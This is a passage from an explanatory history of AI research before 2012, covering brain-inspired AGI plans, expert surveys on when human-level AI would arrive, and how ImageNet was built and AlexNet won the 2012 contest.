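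In the 1990s, neuroscientists had found that some dopamine cells in monkeys' brains behave much like this. They fire at unexpected juice, shift their response to the tone as the monkey learns, and go quiet when expected juice doesn't come. Peter Dayan, who supervised Legg's work at the Gatsby Unit, had helped develop this interpretation. Legg admitted that the evidence didn't yet show which version of the method the brain uses. The candidates included Q-learning, which rates an action as if the agent will make the best choices afterwards, and Sarsa, which rates it as if the agent will keep behaving as it does now. The brain also seemed to switch between quick habits and planning with an internal model of the world.

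Legg called the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, "the really tough nut to crack". He suspected that neuroscientists' work on it would be of little use to AGI for at least five years, so he looked to machine learning for a substitute. He guessed that within ten years somebody would develop "sufficiently powerful hierarchical temporal generative models" to fill the role of the cortex. Such models build abstract features out of simpler ones (hierarchical), handle sequences (temporal), and can produce likely examples of their input as well as recognise them (generative). He listed several candidates, starting with deep belief networks.

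Geoffrey Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh introduced deep belief networks in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets* (2006). They dealt with the difficulty of training many layers at once by training one layer at a time, without labels. The building block is a restricted Boltzmann machine, which has one layer of visible units for the data and one of hidden units for features. An image switches on some of the hidden units, these produce a reconstruction of the image, and the reconstruction switches on hidden units again. The training program then adjusts each connection:

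change in weight = step size × (how often both units are on with real data − how often both are on with reconstructions)

The network's reconstructions gradually come to resemble the data. The hidden units' activity then becomes the data for a second machine, whose hidden units learn features of features, and so on. Once Hinton and his colleagues had fine-tuned the whole stack, it misclassified 1.25% of a standard set of handwritten digits, compared with 1.4% for a support vector machine. The lead was narrow and the problem was easy, but the result showed that a deep network could compete.

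Legg's plan to combine a learned hierarchy with reinforcement learning addressed a gap in the earlier work on AIXI. Veness and colleagues' agent could learn from rewards but couldn't process real images. A learned hierarchy could in principle reduce millions of pixels to a short description of the scene, which reinforcement learning could then use to select actions. Legg did not explain how to connect the two, and he told one reader that there were still "serious mountains to be climbed" in the technical details.

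Another reader had read a fair number of neuroscience papers and found almost nothing that seemed relevant to AGI. Legg answered that people had told him for years that reinforcement learning had nothing to do with AGI, so finding it in the brain was a useful hint. Each hint narrows the range of designs to consider. This is a reasonable argument for trying reinforcement learning but weak support for the whole plan, since he had learned least from the brain about the half he expected to be hardest. He was also quick to dismiss other sources of hints. When the researcher Carl Shulman pointed out that Josh Tenenbaum of MIT, an expert in both AI and neuroscience, strongly disagreed with his estimates, Legg replied that Tenenbaum's field, cognitive science, seemed speculative and unlikely to help.

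Legg presented parts of this plan to several audiences. *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's* (Wood, 2009) describes a talk he gave to about 50 people in London in October 2009. On his last slide, Legg assumed that by the early 2020s ordinary desktop computers would be about a hundred times faster than the machine in the blog post, and that researchers would have mastered deep belief networks and understood how the brain learns from rewards. In this scenario, many groups would be working on brain-like AGI, the most promising would get time on the largest supercomputers, and nobody would yet have a practical theory of how to make it safe. In March 2010 Legg told a seminar in Oxford that the brain's architecture offered useful design insights for AGI, according to the abstract of *What can the architecture of the brain teach us about artificial intelligence?* (Oxford Martin School, 2010).

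### Numenta and Vicarious

Two Californian companies also modelled their work on the brain. Jeff Hawkins, known for the PalmPilot hand-held computer, founded Numenta in 2005 with Donna Dubinsky and Dileep George. In his book *On Intelligence* (2004), Hawkins had argued that the whole cortex runs essentially one algorithm, which stores sequences of patterns and uses them to predict what comes next. He thought that understanding this algorithm would make it possible to build intelligent machines, though he neither expected nor intended them to resemble people. His aim was general in that he wanted one method for every kind of data.

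Numenta called its method hierarchical temporal memory. In the version published around 2010, a typical region has about 2,000 columns of cells, of which only about 2% are active at once. This sparseness helps the system tell patterns apart. If two unrelated patterns each activate 40 of 2,000 columns at random, they will share fewer than one column on average, so an overlap of 20 is very unlikely to occur by chance. Cells also form connections to the cells that were active just before them, which lets the region predict its next input and distinguish the same note in two different melodies. By 2012 Numenta was turning the method into a product that made predictions from streams of business data, a much narrower scope than that of Hawkins's theory.

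Legg recommended *On Intelligence* as "a fun read" for beginners but found little original in it. He thought its main merit was introducing ideas from neuroscience to people outside the field.

George left Numenta and founded Vicarious in 2010 with the entrepreneur D. Scott Phoenix. They concentrated on vision, which Phoenix called the biggest challenge for robots because the same object can take on millions of shapes depending on the angle, and more depending on the light. In 2013 the company announced that its software could solve CAPTCHAs, the distorted letters that websites use to keep programs out, and said it had surpassed deep learning. It kept the details secret, so outsiders couldn't judge the claim. *Helping robots see the big picture* (Bohannon, 2014) quotes George as saying that the method came from how the human brain processes visual information, not from deep learning. His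 goal was a robot with the visual abilities of a three-year-old, which he thought was still a few years away.

That goal is closer to AGI than it sounds, because a three-year-old can learn a new object from one or two examples and recognise it anywhere. Poggio told Bohannon that the deep networks of 2014 needed far more examples. Vicarious, Numenta and DeepMind all saw the brain as the best guide to general intelligence, but they disagreed about how closely an engineer should follow it. None of them had chosen the kind of network that won the ImageNet challenge in 2012.

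### Google's deep learning project

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning professor at Stanford, started a deep learning project at Google in 2011 with the engineers Jeff Dean and Greg Corrado. It later became known as Google Brain. In the free online course he taught that autumn, Ng described his ambition as the "AI dream" of building machines as intelligent as people. He said the goal was a long way off, and that many researchers thought the best route was learning algorithms that try to mimic the brain.

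His main argument was that the brain may use a single learning algorithm for many tasks. Scientists had rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the brain that normally handles hearing, and that part had learned to respond to images. Ng reasoned that if the same tissue can learn either sense, engineers may need to find only one learning procedure rather than write a separate program for each ability. The experiments show that the cortex is flexible, but they don't show that one procedure also covers language and planning, or that artificial neural networks resemble it. Ng told Wired in 2013 that this idea, which Hawkins had helped to popularise, first made him feel that progress on a small part of the dream was possible in his lifetime. This recollection agrees with what he had taught two years earlier.

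The project's best-known early result appeared in June 2012 in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, by Quoc Le, Marc'Aurelio Ranzato, Rajat Monga and colleagues, including Dean and Ng. They tested whether a network could learn to detect something as complex as a face from unlabelled images. They trained a nine-layer network with about one billion connections on 10 million frames of 200 by 200 pixels, each from a different YouTube video. Training took three days on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores in total.

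The network learned by compressing and rebuilding its input. At each stage, training reduced a cost with two parts:

cost = reconstruction error + λ × total activity of the features

The first part makes the features preserve what is in the image, and the second makes the network describe the image with as few active features as possible. The number λ sets the balance between them. Features that suit this purpose capture something common in the data, and YouTube videos contain many faces and cats.

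After training the network without labels, Le and his colleagues used labelled images to look for single units that responded to particular objects. The best face unit correctly classified 81.7% of test images as showing a face or not, compared with 64.8% for answering "no face" every time. The best cat unit scored about 75%, with the same baseline. Newspapers reported that a computer had taught itself to recognise cats. This was true in the limited sense that one unit out of a great many had come to respond more to cats than to other things, though it was often wrong.

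The researchers then trained the network further on labelled images from a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 categories. It picked the right category for 15.8% of images, a relative improvement of 70% over the previous best of 9.3%. (These scores aren't comparable with those from the yearly ImageNet challenge, which has 1,000 categories.) The same network without any training on YouTube images reached 13.6%, so about two-thirds of the gain came from training a very large network on labelled images, and only a third from the unlabelled videos that made the headlines. AlexNet, a few months later, relied on labelled images alone.

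The experiment was evidence that larger networks learn better features, but Ng did not conclude that size would be enough. He told the New York Times that month that it would be fantastic if researchers only had to scale up current algorithms, but his gut feeling was that they still didn't have the right one. Le and his colleagues noted that their network was tiny compared with the human visual cortex, which has about a million times as many neurons and connections.

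### What the deep learning pioneers wanted

Hinton, Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio had kept neural network research going when few others wanted to. What they wrote before 2012 is a better guide to whether they were working towards general intelligence than what they have said since, because their later fame makes it easy to assume that they always were.

Bengio and LeCun came closest to saying that they aimed at general intelligence. *Scaling Learning Algorithms towards AI* (Bengio and LeCun, 2007) begins with a long-term goal of machine learning, which is to find methods that work for perception, reasoning, intelligent control and other kinds of intelligent behaviour. They argued that this required algorithms that could learn very complicated functions with little prior knowledge and little human help. They accepted that no algorithm can learn everything equally well, since every learner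 has to assume something about the world, so they wanted assumptions broad enough for all the tasks an intelligent agent faces. This goal was narrower than Hutter's for AIXI, which he designed for any environment a computer could simulate, but far broader than what most of their colleagues were attempting.

Much of their argument concerned depth. They compared deep networks with shallow methods such as a common type of support vector machine, which judges a new case by its similarity to stored examples. One of their test cases was parity, the problem of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Changing any single digit changes the answer, so a string's nearest neighbours are always misleading. For strings of d digits, they showed that this type of machine needs at least:

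2^(d − 1) stored examples

For 30 digits that is about 537 million. A deep circuit can solve the same problem with 29 simple units in five layers. Each unit in the first layer outputs whether its two digits differ, each unit in the next compares two of those outputs, and so on until one answer remains. Bengio and LeCun believed that vision and language also have this layered structure. But parity is an artificial problem, and training may not find a compact deep solution even when one exists. In 2007 this was a good reason to work on deep networks, but not proof that they would succeed.

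Bengio returned to the theme in *Learning Deep Architectures for AI* (2009), which discusses "AI-level tasks" such as vision and language. The ambition is in both titles, but neither work is a plan for a complete general system or uses the term "AGI" for its goal. LeCun's recollections in 2014 were mostly about vision. He told Bohannon that researchers had copied the layered structure of the visual system because "the brain was the only fully functioning vision system known", and that progress had then stalled for lack of computers and data.

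Hinton described a different aim in his professional biography from these years. He wanted to discover a learning procedure that could find complex structure in large sets of data, and to show that this is how the brain learns to see. Success would have been very useful to anyone building an AGI, but Hinton presented the aim as a question about learning and the brain, so listing him among the AGI researchers of 2010 would go beyond what he wrote.

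There is less evidence that Ilya Sutskever, Hinton's doctoral student and a co-author of AlexNet, was aiming at general intelligence. His papers before 2012 deal with particular problems in training neural networks. *Generating Text with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Martens and Hinton, 2011) describes a network trained to predict the next character in a text, and suggests that a far larger one might do much better through brute force alone. This shows that he had early faith in scale, but not that he wanted to build AGI as a student. He later acted on that faith as chief scientist of OpenAI, a laboratory founded in 2015 to build AGI.

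### Researchers who kept quiet about AGI

Legg gave a reason to expect gaps in the public record. A reader of his December 2009 post complained that members of a mailing list for AGI enthusiasts were wasting their time quarrelling endlessly over their different approaches. Legg replied that few AGI researchers spent their time arguing online. Most of those he knew had almost no internet presence and also left AGI out of their papers, "for fear of being labelled a crank" in the academic circles where they worked.

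He gave no names or numbers, and his acquaintances were not a random sample of the field. But he wrote this before deep learning's success gave anyone a reason to claim early ambitions, and he was well placed to know, since he worked in a respected neuroscience unit and took part in the AGI conferences. At the 2010 meeting he chaired a session on universal search, according to the AGI Conference's *AGI-10 Press Release*. Schmidhuber's group presented several papers there, including one on finding small neural networks. The group also worked in mainstream machine learning, and someone who read only its pattern recognition papers would not have guessed what Schmidhuber hoped they would lead to.

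Public declarations therefore give only a minimum count of the people who hoped to build general intelligence. A search for "AGI" finds Goertzel, Wang and Hassabis but misses Bengio and LeCun, who described a similar long-term goal in other words. The people it misses are also unlikely to be typical, because the fear of looking like a crank was stronger among those whose jobs and grants depended on academic reviewers than among those who ran their own companies or worked outside universities. The ambition probably looked more eccentric in 2010 than it was, because the people who could have made it respectable had the most to lose by admitting to it.

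It is impossible to say how large the undercount was, and recollections collected since 2012 may lead to an overcount instead, because an early belief in AGI has become something to be proud of. Researchers who privately aimed at human-level AI could also work towards it for decades without expecting to see it. Bengio and LeCun called their goal long-term, and Ng told his students that it was a long way off.

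## When did experts expect human-level AI before the 2012 result?

Between 2006 and 2012, several people ran polls on when human-level AI would arrive, and the answers ranged from the 2030s to never. Most of these polls were small and informal. The organisers usually questioned whoever attended a particular conference, and the results varied widely between conferences.

### Two conferences, two answers

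In 2006, Dartmouth College held a conference called AI@50, fifty years after the summer workshop there that founded the field. According to Müller and Bostrom, the audience included every living participant of the 1956 workshop, many other prominent AI researchers, a group of graduate students and a few theoreticians. The organisers asked them 39 multiple-choice questions over three days and collected the answers with wireless voting devices. They did not publish the results but later gave them to Müller, who had attended, and Bostrom.

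On the first day the organisers asked when machines would first be able to "simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Of the 123 people who answered, 23 (19%) expected this within 50 years, or by 2056. Of these, 6 chose "within 10 years", 3 chose 11 to 25 years and 14 chose 26 to 50 years. Another 50 people (41%) chose "more than 50 years", and the remaining 50 chose "never".

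The wording may account for some of this scepticism. A machine that could do every paid job but had no sense of humour would arguably fail to simulate "every other aspect" of intelligence. The answers also don't show whether someone expected success in 2060 or 2600.

The same audience was much more hopeful about brain science. The organisers also asked when people would understand the brain's architecture well enough to simulate human thought on a machine. Of 110 people, 51 said within 50 years and only 15 said never. Perhaps many of them thought engineers would need decades to put that knowledge to use, or took "human thought" to mean less than every aspect of intelligence.

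In March 2009 Ben Goertzel, Seth Baum and Ted Goertzel questioned 21 people at the AGI-09 conference and got much earlier dates. *How Long Till Human-Level AI* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports that eleven of them were academics, including six doctoral students. Most of the others worked for companies or independent research organisations, and one was a patent attorney. All but four were doing AI research.

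Each participant gave a best-guess year for several milestones, along with the years by which they saw a 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% chance of reaching each one. If the best guesses count as 50% dates, the medians were 2030 for passing a third-grade school exam (the level of a nine-year-old), 2040 for the Turing test and 2045 for research of Nobel Prize quality. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014) reports that when some participants asked which Turing test the organisers meant, they were told to imagine a one-hour conversation, because a chatbot might pass a five-minute test with tricks.

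The median estimates had AI reaching the level of a schoolchild before that of a Nobel laureate, but the participants disagreed about the order of the milestones. One thought Nobel-level science would come before the Turing test, because a machine that clever would have to hide its abilities to pass as a person. Another said similarly that a machine would have to fake human irrationality and emotion. A third expected AI to pass the school exam first, but only because advances in language processing might be enough to pass it without the intelligence of a child. They agreed only that superhuman AI would not come before the other milestones.

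Goertzel and his colleagues also asked what would change if AGI research received $100 billion a year. Participants' estimated dates moved by only a few years, although a typing error reduced the sum to $1 billion on some forms. Many participants thought progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people, and several feared that so much money would slow the work by drawing researchers into administration. The list of possible techniques included neural networks, but no specific method had more than a few strong supporters, and most participants preferred to combine several.

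Goertzel and colleagues thought their survey broadly agreed with AI@50 and a 2007 online poll by the futurist Bruce Klein in showing that significant numbers of informed people expected human-level AGI around the middle of the century. This fits their own 21 responses and Klein's 888, whose median fell between 2030 and 2050. It doesn't fit AI@50, where more than four-fifths of the audience expected human-level AI after 2056 or never. In a 2005 poll of 26 contributors to reports on new technologies, few of whom worked in AI, the median date for a machine equivalent to the human brain was also late, at 2085.

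### Later polls and other definitions

The next poll used a stricter standard than the Turing test. It was completed by 35 people, about 41% of those present, at the Winter Intelligence conference that the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford held in January 2011. *Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) defined human-level machine intelligence as a machine that can substitute for people in "virtually all cognitive tasks", including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills.

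The median respondent gave this a 10% chance by 2028, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2150. A quarter of the 50% dates were 2040 or earlier and a quarter were 2080 or later, with the latest at 3050. Two people thought it would never happen. Three others put the chance that it would ever happen between 50% and 90%, so they had no 90% date.

Many people in the Oxford group had also attended AGI-09, and Müller and Bostrom called the Oxford group "a bit more guarded". Among the AGI-09 milestones, Nobel-quality research is the closest match to the Oxford definition. The Oxford median was five years later than the AGI-09 date for that milestone at a 50% chance, and fifty years later at a 90% chance.

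Sandberg and Bostrom found no significant difference between philosophers, AI researchers and other academics, but with only eight people from AI and robotics and six from philosophy, they could have detected only a very large one. They also asked how likely Watson was to win at Jeopardy! a few weeks later, in February. The median answer was 64.5%, and Watson won. This is weak evidence that the group was good at forecasting, but a single quiz show result doesn't show whether people can forecast well decades ahead.

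Respondents could also name a milestone that would put human-level AI within five years. Their answers included a machine as clever as a rat, a toddler-level AGI, an AI that could do AI research as well as a person, and victory in an Oxford Union-style debate. One respondent mentioned recognising particular objects, such as dining chairs or parking spaces, within an undifferentiated set, but nobody suggested a large fall in the error rate of programs that sort photographs.

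Posting as Anders3 in *When will we get our robot overlords* (2011), Sandberg called the poll a small study of a self-selected group that "doesn't prove anything in particular". He noticed that its results fitted those of AGI-09 and Klein's poll, and thought that people who answer such surveys tend to have similar mental models. If so, the respondents did not reach their dates independently, and the agreement between these polls is weaker evidence than it looks.

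To reach a wider group, Alexander Kruel, a member of the LessWrong forum, began emailing researchers in 2011, including several with no connection to AGI, and published their replies. He interviewed 37 people, but according to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* (2014), only 20 gave all three dates. Their medians were 2025, 2035 and 2070, each earlier than the corresponding Oxford median.

Nilsson found Kruel's phrase "human-level machine intelligence" too vague, so he substituted a version of his own jobs test, which requires AI to perform about 80% of human jobs at least as well as people do. He gave a 10% chance of this by 2030, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2100. Peter Bentley of University College London called human-level intelligence "a largely meaningless phrase" and wished researchers were on track to build something as clever as a frog. Hector Levesque, an expert on knowledge representation,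 answered "No idea". The computer scientist David Plaisted also gave no date, but wrote that human-level intelligence always seems to come later than people think.

The median of 2035 covers little more than half of Kruel's interviewees, and leaves out Plaisted, Levesque and Bentley because they named no years. If most of the others left out were also sceptics, the group as a whole expected human-level AI considerably later. The interviewees also answered under different definitions, because Kruel switched to the narrower standard of science, mathematics, engineering and programming after readers complained that "human-level" was confusing his respondents. Unlike Oxford's definition, that standard doesn't mention common sense or social skills.

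The table puts the polls side by side.

| Poll | Answers | What the machine must do | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI@50, 2006 | 123 | Simulate every aspect of human intelligence | not asked | after 2056 | not asked |
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 | Pass a third-grade exam | 2020 | 2030 | 2075 |
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 | Pass the Turing test | 2020 | 2040 | 2075 |
| AGI-09, 2009 | 21 | Do Nobel-quality research | 2020 | 2045 | 2100 |
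| Winter Intelligence, 2011 | 35 | Replace people in virtually all cognitive tasks | 2028 | 2050 | 2150 |
| Kruel, 2011–2012 | 20 | Match people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming (later wording) | 2025 | 2035 | 2070 |

The AI@50 entry is the median of respondents' single guesses, with "never" counted as later than any date. In all the other polls, AGI researchers and people interested in the future of AI made up a large part of the sample, so the results show what those groups expected and are a poor guide to the views of AI researchers in general. Müller and Bostrom began a larger poll in November 2012, but this was just after the 2012 result.

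### Measuring the distance already covered

Robin Hanson, an economist who had worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, doubted that experts could say much about the distant future. He instead asked them what share of the gap between their own subfield and human-level ability had closed over the previous twenty years, and whether progress was speeding up.

He first put this to a few veterans of a conference on uncertainty in AI, where he had presented a paper in the summer of 2012. Hanson, in *AI Progress Estimate*, reports that they roughly shared his own guess of 5–10%, with no noticeable acceleration. At a constant speed, the time still needed is:

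years left = 20 × (100 − percentage covered) / percentage covered

A subfield that has covered 10% of the distance would need another 180 years, and one that has covered 5% would need another 380. Hanson concluded more loosely that human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries.

Hanson did not think the field was doing badly. The demonstration that impressed him most at the conference was a program that described simple videos in sentences. Human judges found that 26.7% of its sentences were true of the video and only 7.9% described something important in it. He considered this a real achievement, given how hard the problem was.

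Only those first conversations clearly took place before AlexNet. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists answers that Hanson collected from 2012 to 2017. The next two came from Melanie Mitchell, who put progress in analogical reasoning at 5%, and Murray Shanahan, who said 10% for knowledge representation. Hanson added these answers, neither of which concerned vision, in October and December 2012, after the ImageNet result was out.

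The method has a clear advantage in that experts know the last twenty years of their subfield first-hand, whereas nobody has expertise in the next fifty. AI Impacts also points out that people's usual optimism about their own projects should affect their answers less when the question is about the past. But nobody had a scale for measuring the distance to human-level ability, so a figure of 5% may express little more than an impression that a lot remains to be done.

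The step from subfields to AI as a whole is also uncertain. AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* raises the possibility that a system could count as AGI once a few important subfields reach human level, or that AGI needs some subfields that don't exist yet. Most importantly, the calculation assumes steady progress, so it can't account for a new method that achieves more in two years than the old ones did in twenty. Hanson's respondents had seen no acceleration, which is some reason not to predict any but doesn't rule out a sudden change.

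### Shane Legg's forecast in numbers

Legg gave the most precise personal forecast of the period. For ten years he had predicted roughly human-level AGI in 2025, and in his December 2009 blog post, *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING*, he tried to describe his uncertainty. His most likely year was still 2025, but his mean was 2028 because he gave some probability to the years between 2030 and 2040. He put 90% probability on the range from 2018 to 2036. On the last day of 2011 he left the forecast unchanged, assuming that nothing like a nuclear war intervened, and specified that it was a log-normal distribution.

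A log-normal distribution suits waiting times, because it excludes negative values and leaves room for long delays. The wait is as likely to be more than twice the median as less than half of it. Two parameters describe the curve. The first, μ, sets the median, and the second, σ, sets the spread:

mode = e^(μ − σ²)

median = e^μ

mean = e^(μ + σ²/2)

Counting from the start of 2010, Legg's mode is 15 years away and his mean is 18. Dividing the mean by the mode removes μ:

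18 / 15 = e^(1.5σ²)

σ² = ln(1.2) / 1.5 ≈ 0.12, so σ ≈ 0.35

The median is the mean divided by e^(σ²/2), which comes to 16.9 years. Legg's forecast therefore implies a 50% chance of human-level AI by about 2027 and about a 5% chance that it arrives after 2040. Counting from 2012, when he had just restated the forecast, hardly changes either figure.

Legg's 90% region, 2018 to 2036, provides a check on this reconstruction. The shortest range that holds 90% of the curve's probability is 2018 to 2037, only a year longer than his. A range with 5% of the probability on each side would run from about 2019 to 2040, which doesn't match what he wrote. If he meant the shortest range, he left about 2% for arrival before 2018 and about 9% for arrival after 2036, so he thought a late arrival was more likely than an early one.

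Kruel also interviewed Legg, who in 2011 gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050. These dates imply a different distribution from the one on Legg's blog, as the table shows.

| | 10% | 50% | 90% | Chance of arrival after 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-normal forecast, counted from 2010 | 2021 | 2027 | 2036 | under 1% |
| Answer to Kruel, 2011 | 2018 | 2028 | 2050 | 10% |

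Legg's blog forecast and his interview answers give almost the same 50% date, but the interview gives at least ten times as much probability to human-level AI arriving after 2050. A change of mind doesn't explain the difference well, since Legg said at the end of the same year that his blog forecast was unchanged. The difference may come from the form of the answers. The blog forecast was a log-normal curve, and choosing its mode and mean also fixes the probability of very late dates, whereas Kruel asked for the 90% date directly. Both forecasts were sincere, but a late arrival would count much more heavily against the one on the blog.

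At the end of 2011, Legg added a shorter-term prediction that an "impressive proto-AGI" would arrive within eight years. He meant a system with basic vision, hearing, movement and language abilities, nearly all of them learned, that could also solve simple, unfamiliar problems.

### Why the forecasters disagreed

Legg based his dates on expected progress in computing power and neuroscience, and his case for computing power was the stronger one. People had told him in 1990 and again in 2000 that supercomputer power couldn't keep growing exponentially for another decade, and they had been wrong both times. He expected the fastest machine to approach 10²⁰ calculations per second before 2030. He had also asked leading neuroscientists whether they would understand reinforcement learning in the brain within ten years, and they told him they already had a pretty good idea of how it worked.

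He had no such assurance about the cortex, only a guess that machine learning would supply a substitute within ten years. If the substitute took thirty years, the forecast would be wrong even with faster computers and a good theory of dopamine. His narrow 90% region therefore depended on the step he knew least about.

In a comment on the post, Carl Shulman objected more to Legg's confidence than to his date. He argued that if other people with similar ability and knowledge would give very different forecasts, Legg needed a good explanation of why they were wrong before putting a 90% probability on an 18-year window. Legg replied that he knew very few people who followed all three of theoretical neuroscience, AGI design and the growth of computing, and that those he had asked gave roughly similar estimates. He admitted there was probably selection bias in whom he asked and in who chose to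 study all these subjects.

Shulman next reported that Tenenbaum also disagreed most strongly with the 90% figure. Legg replied, "Let's hope that he's right," which suggests that Tenenbaum expected a longer wait. But Shulman gave no date or probability for Tenenbaum, so the exchange shows only that a well-qualified person rejected the forecast.

The best-known public argument over timelines came in October 2011, when Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published the essay *The Singularity Isn't Near* in MIT Technology Review. It disputed the prediction by Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and writer, of a "singularity" around 2045, when machine intelligence would far exceed human intelligence. Kurzweil based this on what he called the law of accelerating returns. Because each advance in technology helps produce the next, he expected the 21st century to bring "more like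 20,000 years of progress". The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quoted that passage alongside Allen and Greaves's reply.

Allen and Greaves accepted that computers would get faster but thought the software would not keep pace. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* summarizes their argument that human-level AI needs suitable software, which people could get in three ways. They could understand the brain scientifically in detail, find a way to duplicate it, or build something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought the first was unlikely by 2045 because brain science was still at a very early stage and would have to speed up enormously.

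They expected it to slow down instead because of what they called the "complexity brake". The closer researchers look at the brain, the more variation they find between neurons, so each discovery also reveals how much remains unexplained. Copying the brain would not avoid the problem. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* highlights their comparison with a bird, whose flight can't be simulated from a complete diagram of its anatomy without also knowing how the parts work together.

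This is a strong argument against anyone who expects faster chips alone to produce a mind. Legg didn't expect that, and he too had little hope that research on the cortex would help early on. But Allen and Greaves thought advanced software required a prior scientific understanding of human cognition, whereas Legg wanted only hints from the brain and expected machine learning to do the rest.

The complexity brake is a much weaker argument against the third route, building an equivalent from scratch. Engineers built aeroplanes without fully understanding how birds fly, and the survey form at the Winter Intelligence conference earlier that year had used the same comparison. Of the 32 people who answered, 12 expected the first human-level machine to be completely artificial, related to the brain as a plane is to a bird. Another 12 expected it to take substantial inspiration from biology, and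 only 8 expected a close copy. Most respondents were forecasting a machine whose designers might not need the detailed knowledge of the brain that Allen and Greaves considered distant. But nobody in 2011 could point to a working design for such a machine, so Allen and Greaves had reasonable doubts about the date.

Kurzweil replied in the same magazine within days. In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), he complained that Allen had borrowed the title of his 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, apparently without having read it. Allen cited only an essay from 2001, and Kurzweil said the article did not address the book's arguments. One argument directly relevant to the complexity brake was that the genome, which contains the instructions for growing a brain, holds far less information than a description of every connection in an adult brain. Kurzweil inferred that the brain's basic design must be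 simpler than its finished wiring suggests, and that researchers could work it out.

The genome limits how much design there is to discover, but a short set of instructions can still be very hard to understand. The genome also works inside a living cell, and the resulting brain needs years of experience before it can reason like an adult. Kurzweil's reply therefore weakens the claim that brain science must get harder without end, but it gives no particular support to the 2045 date.

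## What happened in the 2012 ImageNet contest, and why did a neural network win?

The next big advance in AI came from a contest in sorting photographs. The contest depended on a very large collection of labelled images. Fei-Fei Li, a computer-vision researcher who was not working on neural networks at the time, began building the collection at Princeton in 2007.

### How Li's group built ImageNet

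As a doctoral student, Li had collected about 9,000 images in 101 categories and found that vision programs did better with larger and more varied training data. According to Understanding AI, which draws on her memoir, she then became obsessed with an estimate that the average person recognises about 30,000 kinds of object. She wanted a collection that covered everything people commonly see, but a mentor told her she had taken the idea "way too far".

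Li took her categories from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning and arranges the meanings in a hierarchy, so that "husky" comes under "working dog", which comes under "dog". To fill the categories with images, Deng, Dong and colleagues sent each category's synonyms to several image search engines, then repeated the searches in Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian (*ImageNet*, 2009). This produced over 10,000 candidate images per category on average, but only about one search result in ten was correct, so people had to check them all.

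Li and her student Jia Deng calculated that Princeton undergraduates would need more than 18 years to do this. They used Amazon Mechanical Turk instead, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and finished in about two years. Several workers voted on each image, and harder categories needed more votes. Two votes in favour and none against meant a 97% chance that a picture showed a cat, but only an 83% chance that it showed a Burmese cat. A separate group of people checked a sample of the categories and found that 99.7% of the images were correctly labelled. The 2009 version had 3.2 million images in 5,247 categories, and ImageNet later grew to about 14 million images in nearly 22,000 categories.

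### The rules and the scores

Li's group launched the yearly contest in 2010 to attract interest in the collection. Entrants received about 1.2 million labelled photographs in 1,000 categories for training. Their programs then had to label at least 100,000 new photographs, whose labels the organisers kept secret.

Each photograph had only one official label, even if it showed several things. A picture labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple, and a program could not know which one the organisers had chosen. They therefore allowed five guesses per photograph:

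top-5 error = photographs where all five guesses are wrong / all test photographs

Random guessing would give an error of 99.5%. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that two other measures ranked the entries in the same order. One counted only the first guess, and the other treated confusing two dog breeds as a smaller mistake than confusing a dog with a ship.

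| Year | Winner | Top-5 error | Runner-up | Top-5 error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC and two universities | 28.2% | Xerox | 33.6% |
| 2011 | Xerox and a partner | 25.8% | Amsterdam and Trento | 31.0% |
| 2012 | Toronto (AlexNet) | 15.3%, or 16.4% without extra training data | Tokyo | 26.2% |

The Toronto team was Geoffrey Hinton and his graduate students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever. They entered as "SuperVision", and the name AlexNet came later. They also won a second task, in which a program had to name the object and draw a box around it. Their error, again without extra training data, was 34.2%, compared with 50.0% for Oxford.

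AlexNet's lead was too large to be due to chance. With 100,000 test photographs, Russakovsky and colleagues put the 99.9% confidence interval for the error rate at 16.0–16.8% for AlexNet and 25.7–26.7% for Tokyo. ImageNet's own analysis found that AlexNet beat Tokyo in nearly every category, so the lead didn't depend on a few easy ones.

Comparisons between years are less exact because the organisers changed 321 of the 1,000 categories in 2011 and replaced another 90 with dog breeds in 2012, which may have made the task harder. But the Toronto team also tested their network on the 2010 photographs. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) reports a top-5 error of 17.0% on that test, compared with 25.7% for the best result published since the 2010 contest.

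### Why AlexNet has two scores

Both contest scores came from averaging the predictions of several networks, although "AlexNet" usually refers to a single network. One network alone had a top-5 error of 18.2%, and averaging five similar networks reduced it to 16.4%. For the 15.3% entry, the team added two networks that it had first trained on all of ImageNet, which by then had 15 million images, and then trained further on the contest photographs.

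The fairer figure to compare with Tokyo's runner-up entry is 16.4%, because that entry also combined several classifiers and used no extra training images. The single network would still have won by eight percentage points.

The other teams used the standard two-stage method with hand-designed features. They were skilled, but their refinements were now gaining them only fractions of a percentage point. Tokyo described each photograph with four kinds of measurements, covering features such as edges, colour, texture and overall layout. According to ImageNet's official results, the team submitted four versions that combined these measurements in different ways, and their errors ranged only from 26.2% to 27.0%. Oxford added two further stages of classification to its basic system and gained about 0.2 points.

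### How the network processes a photograph

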